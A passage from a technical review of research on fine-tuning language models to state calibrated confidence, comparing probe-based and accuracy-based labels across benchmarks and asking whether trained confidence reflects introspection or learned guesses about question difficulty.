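The likely obstacle is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to reproduce how often each number occurs. Suppose that ten questions look alike to the model, which always answers seven of them correctly and never answers the other three correctly. Their measured-accuracy labels are 100 for seven and 1 for three, while a calibrated probe gives all ten a score of 70. On similar new questions, a student trained on measured accuracy will write 100 in about 70% of its responses and 1 in the rest, more or less at random. Its answers are right 70% of the time in both cases, so its ECE is

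$$0.7 \times |0.70 - 1.00| + 0.3 \times |0.70 - 0.01| \approx 0.42.$$

The student trained on the probe's labels states a confidence of 70 every time and has an ECE of 0. Both sets of labels have nearly the same average, but only training on the probe's labels leads the student to state that average.

The results on questions the model can't answer are consistent with such scatter. If the measured-accuracy student had stated its average confidence of 0.292 every time, its Brier score on those questions would have been about 0.09. The actual score was 0.219, so it must often have stated much higher confidence.

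ConfTuner's result also supports this. It learns from single outcomes, which contain all the variation that the hidden state doesn't reveal, plus a lot of sampling noise. Yet its out-of-domain ECE was 0.125, against 0.227 for measured-accuracy training, so unlearnable variation in the labels doesn't seem to be enough to ruin calibration. A likely reason is ConfTuner's loss, which treats confidence as a quantity and is lowest when confidence equals the average outcome. Training far fewer weights, using LoRA, may also help by leaving less room for memorising individual questions.

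*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes a training method that would help separate these explanations. It adds LoRA matrices and a linear output that produces a single number, and trains both with a squared-error loss on measured accuracy, so the best prediction for questions that look alike is their average accuracy. The paper cites work from 2022 in which such an output did better than training the model to write the number. If measured-accuracy labels did as well as probe labels in this set-up, their earlier shortfall would be due to the way the student writes its confidence, not to the labels themselves. The method isn't a substitute for training stated confidence, though, because the adapted network can no longer answer questions.

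### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions put measured accuracy at a disadvantage as a training target, because lucky guesses count as right answers. Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU with 10,235 training questions from 40 knowledge subjects, shuffling the options for every training sample. They split the training questions in half and scored each half with a probe fitted to the other, so that no probe labelled a question it was fitted on. They tested on another 1,502 MMLU questions and, out-of-domain, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which have ten options instead of four.

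| Qwen3-14B | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU | Brier, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | Brier, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.697 | 0.160 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.030 | 0.857 | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.828 | 0.137 |
| Measured-accuracy labels | 0.109 | 0.783 | 0.137 | 0.130 | 0.773 | 0.149 |
| Probe labels | 0.023 | 0.854 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.843 | 0.122 |
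| Question-level probe labels | 0.023 | 0.856 | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.848 | 0.120 |

Measured-accuracy labels improved the ranking but worsened the ECE on MMLU. On Ministral, in a single training run, they barely changed the ECE (from 0.117 to 0.113), while probe labels lowered it to 0.027.

Lucky guesses don't explain this result. Even with them included, accuracy measured over ten samples estimated a question's true accuracy with a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.255 for the average probe score. The difference in label quality was even larger than on TriviaQA, yet the student trained on the more accurate label again did worse.

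When asked the same question repeatedly with the options in the same order, the student trained on measured accuracy stated confidences with a standard deviation of 0.198, compared with 0.088 for the student trained on probe labels. Its confidence also moved twice as much as the other student's when only the order of the options changed.

Scatter in the stated confidence worsened the Brier score even when the average was right. The students answered each of 81 MMLU questions correctly between 35% and 65% of the time, with an average accuracy of 50.2%. The measured-accuracy student stated an average confidence of 49.5% on these questions, but its Brier score was 0.387. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The student with probe labels was too confident on average, at 60.7%, but had a much better Brier score of 0.276. Xi and colleagues also attribute this difference to the spread in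 stated confidence.

### Students that do better than the probe

The MMLU-Pro student is better calibrated than the probe that supplied its labels. It closes 182% of the gap in ECE and 111% of the gap in AUROC. The ECE percentage is large mainly because the original gap was only 0.038, but the Brier score also fell below the probe's, from 0.137 to 0.122.

In Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, recovery was 91–115% for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so some student models also ranked answers better than their probe. Their ranking remained fairly good on two sets of questions outside the training distribution, with AUROCs of 0.757 on NQ and 0.834 on PopQA.

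How good a result the 91% is depends on how it was calculated. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli gets 77.5% by dividing the student's AUROC by that of its labels. This ratio makes a student look better than it is, because even ranking answers at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is 62.5% of the AUROC of a probe that scores 0.80. A student with 91% of that probe's AUROC would score 0.728 and have only 76% of the probe's advantage over chance.

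The newer percentages may instead be shares of that advantage:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{student}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - 0.5}$$

The published AUROCs fit the second formula more easily. Cacioli gives a range of 0.76–0.88 for the probes, excluding one 72-billion-parameter model. Even against the weakest of these probes, a simple ratio of 115% would require a student with an AUROC of at least 0.874, but the best of the three published averages for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models is 0.836. Under the second formula, a student at 0.80 and a probe at 0.76 would be enough. The first formula remains possible if another model did much better. Both formulas use AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

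A student can do better than its teacher because it doesn't have to copy the teacher's mistakes. If the probe scores some questions too high and similar ones too low, with no learnable pattern, the student will tend to learn the average of those scores. The student can also use information from the whole text and every layer of the network, while Xi and colleagues' probe reads one layer at one token. A more flexible classifier at that token was not consistently better than the linear probe, so any extra information probably comes from elsewhere in the network.

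Training may also change the hidden states. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* predicts that a linear probe should recover a model's evaluation of its own answers more easily after training, and tests this on Llama-3.1-8B. If this happens in Xi and colleagues' students, they could report more than the probe on the original model recovers. A probe fitted to the student's hidden states would be the better reference, and it might reveal a gap that the original probe doesn't show.

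Part of an apparent advantage in AUROC can arise because the models being compared gave different answers. A student whose right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart gets a higher AUROC even if it is no better at assessing its own answers. This is unlikely to explain much of the MMLU-Pro result, where the student and the original model were both 80.6% accurate.

The student can even avoid a systematic error in the teacher's scores. On MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe's scores were far too low, but the student trained on TriviaQA probe scores had an ECE of only 0.053. It also ranked answers about as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.872. Low ECE is easy to reach on this test, because the student gets 90% of its answers right and even the original model's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.045. The ranking is more informative, since a student trained on the same kind of traces without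 the probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.718. The student seems to have learned from the probe how to tell easy questions from hard ones without also learning to give scores that are too low.

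## Where does trained confidence fail?

Fine-tuning on trivia improves a model's stated confidence on other factual questions, but less so on very hard ones and very little on those where the model holds a firm misconception. The improvement can disappear on other kinds of task or when the user asks for confidence in a different way. Some training also makes the model's answers less accurate.

### Much harder questions

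SimpleQA-Verified is the hardest factual test that Xi and colleagues used. Their models get about 7% of its questions right, compared with about 70% of the TriviaQA questions they trained on. The last column below gives the Brier score a model would get if it stated its overall accuracy on the set as its confidence in every answer.

| SimpleQA-Verified | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, constant |
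|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.661 | 0.627 | 0.532 | 0.067 |
| Qwen, measured-accuracy labels | 0.193 | 0.648 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Qwen, Probe-SD | 0.113 | 0.671 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, Probe-SD-Q | 0.111 | 0.673 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| Qwen, ConfTuner | 0.109 | 0.769 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Ministral-3-8B, original | 0.761 | 0.531 | 0.671 | 0.059 |
| Ministral, Probe-SD | 0.155 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.066 |
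| Ministral, Probe-SD-Q | 0.134 | 0.684 | 0.093 | 0.066 |

Probe-SD cuts the ECE about fivefold for both models. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the Qwen student's average stated confidence is at most about 19%, for answers that are right 7.6% of the time. Even so, every method in the table has a worse Brier score than the constant.

Most of the remaining error was already present in the probe that supplied the labels. On this set, the probe's ECE for Qwen is 0.089, which is 0.024 below the student's. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the error, because the same student has a higher ECE (0.137) on NQ-open, where it gets 47% of answers right.

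Across the three out-of-domain sets, the Qwen student is overconfident overall. Its stated confidence averages about 38%, while its accuracy is about 28%, calculated from the figures Xi and colleagues give for groups of questions. On the 1,668 questions that the students almost never get right, its stated confidence averages 22%.

Models without this training are also worse calibrated when they lack the facts. *BAS* (2026), an evaluation of stated confidence, found near-zero ECE for frontier and large models on structured multiple-choice questions such as medical exams, but severe overconfidence in harder settings. Xi and colleagues warn that people may trust a model trained with their method more readily once its confidence is usually right, which makes the remaining errors more harmful.

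### Mathematics, medicine and law

On mathematics, Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe still tends to score correct answers higher than incorrect ones, but its scores no longer match how often the answers are correct. On MATH-500, where 94% of the answers are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.398, which is consistent with an average score of about 55%.

This could happen if mathematical text lowered the probe's weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ by the same amount for every answer. The order of the answers would stay the same, but every probability would fall. A drop from 0.94 to 0.55 corresponds to lowering the sum by about 2.6. Someone with a few hundred graded mathematics answers could correct the shift by adjusting $b$, but a user with a new kind of task has no such answers. The student trained on this probe's scores did not show this error, but Xi and colleagues claim calibration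 only for factual questions.

In the later paper *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues tested confidence training across many benchmarks and found that no single training gave calibrated confidence on both reasoning tasks and tasks centred on retrieving or copying information. They found that confidence means different things in these two families of task. Training on one reasoning task often improved calibration on other reasoning tasks and preserved or even raised accuracy.

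Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, found better transfer when the training data were varied. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-70B on questions from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA:

1. They sampled ten answers per question and took the share that agreed with the most common one.
2. They replaced that share with the accuracy of all questions that had the same share. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, agreement of 8 in 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
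3. They added random noise of up to 5 points, so that the model wouldn't memorise a handful of values.
4. They dropped many questions with perfect agreement, so that low labels were well represented.

The models then learned to give the most common answer followed by this confidence. The table shows results on three datasets outside the training mix: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning).

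| Before → after training | ECE, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE, Llama-3.1-70B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

Steyvers and colleagues describe this as a benefit across domains. That holds for medicine and law, but on TruthfulQA calibration got clearly worse in both models. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but underconfidence is a plausible cause. The training questions left after step 4 were hard for the models (GPT-4.1-mini got 21–49% of the matching test questions right), whereas both models get about 80% right on TruthfulQA.

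Training on one dataset transferred much less well to others. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on GSM8K was 0.04 after training on GSM8K and 0.06 after training on all three datasets, but 0.38 after training on TriviaQA alone. Llama's ECE on GSM8K after training on TriviaQA alone was 0.51.

The transfer to NQ and PopQA in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* looks more encouraging, but it is transfer within one kind of task, since both sets consist of short factual questions, as TriviaQA does. The results are also AUROCs, and the TriviaQA probe had a good AUROC on MATH-500 too.

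### A different way of asking

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. A model with one good estimate per question should be able to state each estimate as a number and identify the higher of two.

Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence as a number mostly didn't help it choose which of two questions it was more confident about. The rate at which it chose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more (0.5 is chance) went from 0.59 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA, stayed at 0.67 on MetaMedQA and fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on LegalBench. When the choices were scored by which answer was right, only MetaMedQA improved significantly, from 0.66 to 0.74. Training on comparisons between questions didn't improve the ranking of the stated numbers either.

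Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. But the prompts also differ in timing, which may matter. The model states its confidence as a number after answering, but it chooses between two questions before answering either, and confidence is generally less accurate before the answer.

Training on both tasks together improved the models' numeric confidence. Across the three new domains, it raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama, relative to training on numeric confidence alone. On comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0.67 to 0.73 relative to training on comparisons alone, but Llama fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

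Smaller format changes can be harmless. For example, the Llama model trained with ConfTuner ranked its answers better than the original model did, even when it had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that any measured confidence depends on the procedure that produced it, and recommends that researchers report how they asked for confidence, which answer they scored and what else was in the context.

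### Long answers and agents

These experiments all use short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. A page of text may contain nine true claims and one false one, so a single mark doesn't describe its accuracy. Xi and colleagues did not test long answers because their probe needs a reliable mark for every response. For such answers, they suggest training on a graded measure of factual accuracy.

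Trained confidence can also fail in agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) and *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) begin to address conversations and agents.

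### Models with 70 billion parameters

Cacioli's method became harder to apply as models grew. At 70 billion parameters, the two-stage training in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* closed only 66% of the gap to the probe, and that figure was measured on token probabilities instead of the written number.

Model size alone can't be the obstacle, because Steyvers and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to state more accurate numerical confidence. On GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.83. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.06 and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.73. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.11, but its AUROC only rose from 0.73 to 0.74.

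The choice of training questions may explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-70B's most common answer is right on 88% of TriviaQA questions, so a random sample contains few questions that warrant low confidence. Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the easy questions. Training can go badly when nearly all the labels are high, as Cacioli's Gemma experiment showed. A direct test would be to train the same 70-billion-parameter model on probe labels twice, once with a random sample of questions and once with many of the easy ones removed.

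The probe-based evidence for calibration, as opposed to ranking, stops at much smaller models. Xi and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters.

### The same wrong answer every time

Firm misconceptions are the hardest case for every method. Xi and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions in their multiple-choice experiment by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same in all four orders of the options. The table gives average confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

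| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Same answer, right | Answer changes with the order | Same answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.94 (99%) | 0.85 (42%) | 0.89 (4%) |
| Probe | 0.91 (99%) | 0.57 (42%) | 0.67 (4%) |
| Student, measured-accuracy labels | 0.92 (98%) | 0.51 (44%) | 0.65 (7%) |
| Student, probe labels | 0.91 (98%) | 0.62 (45%) | 0.69 (6%) |

The probe and the students have some information about correctness here, since they assign less confidence to consistently wrong answers than to consistently right ones. But they assign more confidence to consistently wrong answers than to answers that change with the order, which are right almost half the time.

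A label computed from the model's own state can't fix this. Let $s$ stand for everything in that state, including how the model's repeated answers are distributed. The best possible label is then

$$\ell(s) = P(\text{right} \mid s).$$

Suppose 100 questions put the model in the same internal state, and it answers 94 correctly but has misconceptions about the other six. The best confidence label for all 100 is 0.94, which is perfectly calibrated across the group but far too high for the six. Lowering confidence on only those six requires information from outside the model, such as an answer key or a retrieved document.

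A low ECE can hide overconfidence on questions a model almost always gets wrong. Xi and colleagues' student models almost never got 83 of the 1,502 MMLU test questions right, yet the student with probe labels stated 71% confidence on them. Those questions add about 0.039 to its average overconfidence, more than its entire ECE of 0.023. Its underconfidence on 1,065 easy questions offsets this, because it stated 93.5% confidence on them and was right 99.7% of the time.

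Measured accuracy gives such questions the correct label, zero. But on new questions the student doesn't have the correct answers and must rely on its internal state, and it still stated 65% confidence in consistently wrong answers. Such labels could help where misconceptions share a recognisable feature. For example, the model might learn that it often answers questions about popular myths incorrectly. An isolated false belief about York is not part of any such pattern.

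### Incompatible and unstable numbers

A student's confidences can also be inconsistent across samples. At most one of several incompatible answers can be right, so the confidences in them shouldn't add up to more than 1. In Xi and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, the sum averaged 2.29 for the original Qwen and 1.38 for the Probe-SD student. The sum exceeded 2 on 33.3% of questions for the original model and 13.3% for the student.

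Labels that depend only on the question make it hard to keep the student model's confidence in competing answers from adding up to more than 100%. If "York" and "Glasgow" are competing answers to the same question and both get a label of 60%, the student learns to assign them 120% in total.

The student's stated confidence can vary across samples even when its answer stays the same. For 13.1% of the questions, its confidence in the same answer had a standard deviation of at least 0.20. Averaging the confidence over eight samples with the same answer lowered the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.076, but training was meant to produce a usable number from a single response.

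### Lost accuracy

Some confidence training makes the answers worse. The table compares results on the kind of question each model trained on.

| | Training loss or reward covers | Test | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | confidence only | GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% |
| ConfTuner, Qwen3-14B | confidence only | TriviaQA | 72.9% → 73.7% |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | confidence only | TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% |
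| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | answer and confidence | MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | answer and confidence | GSM8K | 29% → 28% |
| Probe-SD from the finished model, Qwen3-14B | whole response | TriviaQA | 72.9% → 72.9% |
| Probe-SD from the finished model, Ministral-3-8B | whole response | TriviaQA | 66.4% → 64.4% |
| Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B, without the filter | answer and confidence | TriviaQA | 57.2% → 49.7% |
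| Hager and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | answer and confidence | MMLU | 61.3% → 53.2% |

None of the methods in the table that train only the confidence reduced accuracy. Training on the answer as well is riskier but doesn't always do harm. Steyvers et al. and Cacioli both trained on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, and only Cacioli's model got much worse. The studies differ in model, data and training settings, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the different results.

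The loss of accuracy can be much larger on other tasks. After training on TriviaQA alone, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell only from 30% to 27%. GPT-4.1-mini may have overfitted to short factual answers, because it made ten passes over just 800 trivia questions, compared with Llama's five. Training on all three datasets kept GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy at 20%. The drop after TriviaQA-only training is easy to miss in the calibration figures, because the model's ECE on GSM8K improved from 0.75 to 0.38 in that run.

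## Does a trained model report its own state or a learned guess about difficulty?

Fine-tuning could improve a model's stated confidence in two ways. The model may learn to use its internal correctness signal, so that the number reflects how well it has recalled a particular fact. Or it may learn from topic and wording which questions it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer with the same training data could. If a trained model answers "York" to the City of Culture question and states 66% confidence, the number could come from weak recall of the city or a rule of thumb that questions about the first holder of a little-known title are hard.

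The difference matters once the model changes. If a later update taught the model that the answer is Glasgow, a confidence number based on recall would rise with the model's accuracy, while one based on how the question looks would stay at 66 and would now be too low.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes the question testable by defining introspection. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and query, does not. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question how far language models can monitor themselves in this sense.

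### Why calibration on new questions doesn't settle it

Let $x$ be everything an outside observer can see, such as the question and the answer, and let $s$ be the model's internal state. The best possible confidence from each source is

$$c_{\text{out}}(x) = P(\text{right} \mid x), \qquad c_{\text{own}}(s) = P(\text{right} \mid s).$$

A model can be perfectly calibrated without reading its own state. Suppose 100 new questions look alike to an outside observer, and the model always answers 70 of them correctly and never the other 30. An observer who states 70% every time has an ECE of 0, and so does a model that reads its own recall and states 100% or 0%. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0, because only the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This separation, called discrimination, is therefore more informative than calibration. But a good AUROC, which measures discrimination,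 is evidence of self-knowledge only if it exceeds what an observer could reach, and that has to be measured.

An observer model can predict very well whether another model's answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, then had it rate answers to other MMLU questions. The table compares its ratings with the probability the answering model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own response is correct.

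| Model that answered | ECE, own signal | ECE, outside rater | AUROC, own signal | AUROC, outside rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.643 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.029 | 0.861 | 0.877 |

The rater's training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, and it had no access to any of these models' hidden states. The comparison favors the rater, because the answering models had no confidence training. Still, it shows that calibration can carry over to new questions and even new models without any internal signal from the answering model.

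### Patching the confidence position

Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, provides the most direct evidence that training connects the internal signal to the output. Copying in the opposite direction should reverse the effect.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli patched the position where the model writes its confidence. The effect was 91% in the forward direction and 89% in reverse, and the model's answer stayed the same in 83% of cases. As a control, Cacioli patched a position in the middle of the question, which did no better than chance. The effect grew almost steadily with depth, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between layer and effect (1 would mean that it grew at every layer).

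Cacioli takes this as evidence that fine-tuning repairs the route from the internal signal to the output, but cautions that the test doesn't trace the effect to specific components of the model.

These results are good evidence about where the confidence is just before the model writes it, but much weaker evidence about where it came from. In the last layer, the hidden state at this position determines the probabilities of the next token, so copying that state must also copy the number, whatever produced it. The effect should therefore grow towards the last layer whether the model is reporting its own state or guessing from the question's wording, because a guess would also have to reach this position.

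The control has a similar weakness. A token in the middle of the question comes before the rest of the question and the answer, so neither account predicts that its hidden state alone would determine the confidence. A more telling test would trace the information back to a position where the trained model has evaluated its answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did for an untrained Gemma.

### Students that follow their teachers

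Xi and colleagues compared three Qwen3-14B students, each trained on either the probe's score, answer agreement, or the original model's stated confidence. They sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions into quarters by how far the original model's stated confidence exceeded the probe's score. The table shows each student's average distance from the probe's score.

| Original stated confidence minus probe score | Student trained on probe scores | Student trained on answer agreement | Student trained on original scores |
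|---|---|---|---|
| −0.56 to −0.01 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| −0.01 to 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| 0.04 to 0.37 | 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| 0.37 to 0.83 | 0.164 | 0.263 | 0.588 |

The students hardly differ where the original model was well calibrated. Where that model was most overconfident, the student trained on the probe moved most of the way to the probe, while the student trained on the original scores stayed as far from the probe as the original model had been (0.575).

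The pattern also held outside the training data. On all four test sets, the student trained on the probe's scores correlated more strongly with the probe (0.76–0.91) than with the original stated confidence (0.49–0.77). The student trained on the original stated confidence correlated more strongly with that confidence (0.73–0.82) than with the probe (0.47–0.77).

Xi and colleagues conclude that each student ends up closest to its own teacher, but the student trained on answer agreement is an exception, as it strayed from its own labels.

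A student could match the probe fairly closely just by learning what hard questions look like, because the probe mostly separates easy questions from hard ones. The agreement-trained student was trained without probe scores, yet its confidence correlated with the probe's at 0.87 on TriviaQA. Shared sensitivity to difficulty would explain this correlation, but so would a shared internal signal.

These students started from the base model, but the probe read the finished model. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes the two models share the relevant representation.

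Students that started from the finished model had an out-of-domain AUROC of 0.774 for Qwen and 0.778 for Ministral, slightly below the 0.783 for both students that started from the base model. If access to the exact hidden states mattered, the students that started from the finished model should have scored higher. The signal may be common to both checkpoints, or it may not be specific to any one model.

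### Can another model predict correctness just as well?

Early researchers assumed that a model was the natural choice for judging its own knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they knew the answer. The predictions partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them.

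In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) questioned whether trained confidence estimates depend on self-knowledge. They used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to judge whether a given answer was correct, with about 20,000 graded examples in the full training set. A thousand examples were enough to beat the methods that needed no training. Capable models could also learn to estimate the uncertainty of other models' answers without access to those models' internals.

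Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, using close to 10,000 graded responses from each model. When the predictors could see the responses, Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were correct more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, as it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

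Xiao and colleagues then gave the predictor only the question, without the response, so that it could not use its own knowledge to grade the answer. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The two models also predicted Qwen's success about equally well. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

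The tie in accuracy doesn't show that the two trained models learned equally well to recognise the questions Llama would miss, or that either learned to do so at all. Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would be about as accurate as either model. AUROC would be a better measure here. But Xiao and colleagues report similar patterns with other model families and without training.

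An outside rater trained on eight models reached an AUROC of 0.852 when it saw only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had answered. Removing the name during training lowered this only to 0.847. Much of the rater's success therefore comes from judging whether the option is right, and knowing which model chose it adds little. Seeing the full response helped further, because a model's phrasing and explanation also indicate whether its answer is right.

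A trained model could improve its stated confidence in the same way, by rereading its answer and checking it against what it knows. This would be more than a guess about difficulty, and the model could then give York and Glasgow different confidence scores. But any other model with similar knowledge could make the same check, so telling right from wrong answers to one question doesn't prove that a model has special access to its own state either.

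### Questions on which two models differ

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the tests reported in *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models agreed in correctness on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An observer model could therefore predict another model's correctness well by detecting whether it would be right itself. The study was designed to remove this problem from comparisons between models.

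One study used probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, either from the target itself or from another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, probes on other models did about as well as probes on the target for two of the three targets on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics.

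The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes using the target's own hidden states now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts stored in a particular model. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

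Part of the 5% factual advantage may come from the outside probe doing badly rather than from the target's own signal being strong. On these questions, the target always fails when the other model succeeds, so a probe that has learned to use the other model's recall as a stand-in for the target's makes systematic errors. These questions also make up only about a fifth of the factual sets, and their outcomes are harder for every probe to predict.

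Even so, a consistent advantage is hard to explain if hidden states contain only what any reader could work out from the question. This is the best evidence here that factual questions produce a model-specific signal that confidence training could use. It doesn't show that such training actually uses the signal, because these models had no confidence training and the experiment didn't involve stated confidence.

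### Self-prediction of behaviour

The strongest results in favour of introspection concern a model's predictions of its own behaviour, not of its correctness. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output or whether they would pick the option that favours wealth. The models had to answer without producing the output or reasoning first.

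1. They fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.
2. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.
3. They compared the two models' predictions of the first model on unseen datasets.

Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour 17% more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. In another experiment, the researchers changed a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it further, without any examples of self-prediction, and its predictions matched the new behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a long story.

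*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that one model may predict a target better than another because of its training data or how it generalises, even if neither has special access to the target. GPT-4o could be worse than Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour just because it generalises from the examples differently. The behaviour-change experiment partly answers this objection, since the new behaviour wasn't in the self-prediction data.

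Later test results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would behave if a prompt were changed. Each model was also trained on the same kind of data about the other, and in both cases it predicted the other model's behavior as well as that model predicted its own.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. Others could predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of its answer than from a different model's explanation, even when the different model was stronger. Access to a private chain of thought could account for some of this advantage, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one.

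These findings are compatible with the weak results on correctness. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by simulation, internally computing what it would output and then reading off the property in question. That is enough to predict the second character of an answer but not whether the answer is correct, because correctly predicting that the model will answer York gives no information about whether York is right. Simulation could, however, show how strongly the model favours York over other cities. Privileged access is therefore more plausible for answer agreement, which depends only on the model, than for accuracy, which also depends on the facts.

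### Does training change the internal signal?

Training a model to report an existing signal may also change the signal, though it doesn't have to. Probe-SD updates every weight, and its students recall the right answer more often than the original model, so the state they would be reporting has changed too.

Results from Kapoor and colleagues suggest that training can make correctness easier to read from a model's hidden states. They compared a small classifier on frozen last-layer hidden states with the same classifier on a model whose hidden states LoRA could alter. On multiple-choice MMLU, the frozen version beat the untrained methods. On a version without answer options, good performance required training the hidden states too. However, the last layer may not have been the best one to test, since Xi and colleagues' probes worked best in the middle of the network. LoRA might only have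 carried forward information that was already present there.

Testing a confidence-trained student would take both the original probe, with its weights unchanged, and a new probe fitted to the student's hidden states. If the original probe still predicts the student's correctness well, the old signal has survived. If only the new probe does, the information is there but in a different form. If the new probe predicts correctness better than any probe that could be fitted to the original model, training has added information or made existing information easier to extract.

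The student's hidden state close to the confidence token contains the number it is about to write, so the new probe could succeed there by reading that number. A fairer test would take the hidden state from a run where the prompt doesn't ask for confidence. A student trained on shuffled labels would be a useful control.

### An experiment that could decide

To distinguish self-report from a learned guess, researchers need to change what the model knows while keeping the question the same. They also need a second model of similar ability, trained on the same questions, answers and confidence labels, that can use everything visible in the text but cannot access the first model's state.

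The intervention has to change the first model's accuracy, not just its confidence. The researcher could disrupt the model's recall, for instance by adding noise to the hidden states at the words "European City of Culture". This is better than steering along the direction that a probe reads, which could change the stated number directly. Both models then rate the first model's answers, and the researcher compares the change in stated confidence with the change in accuracy.

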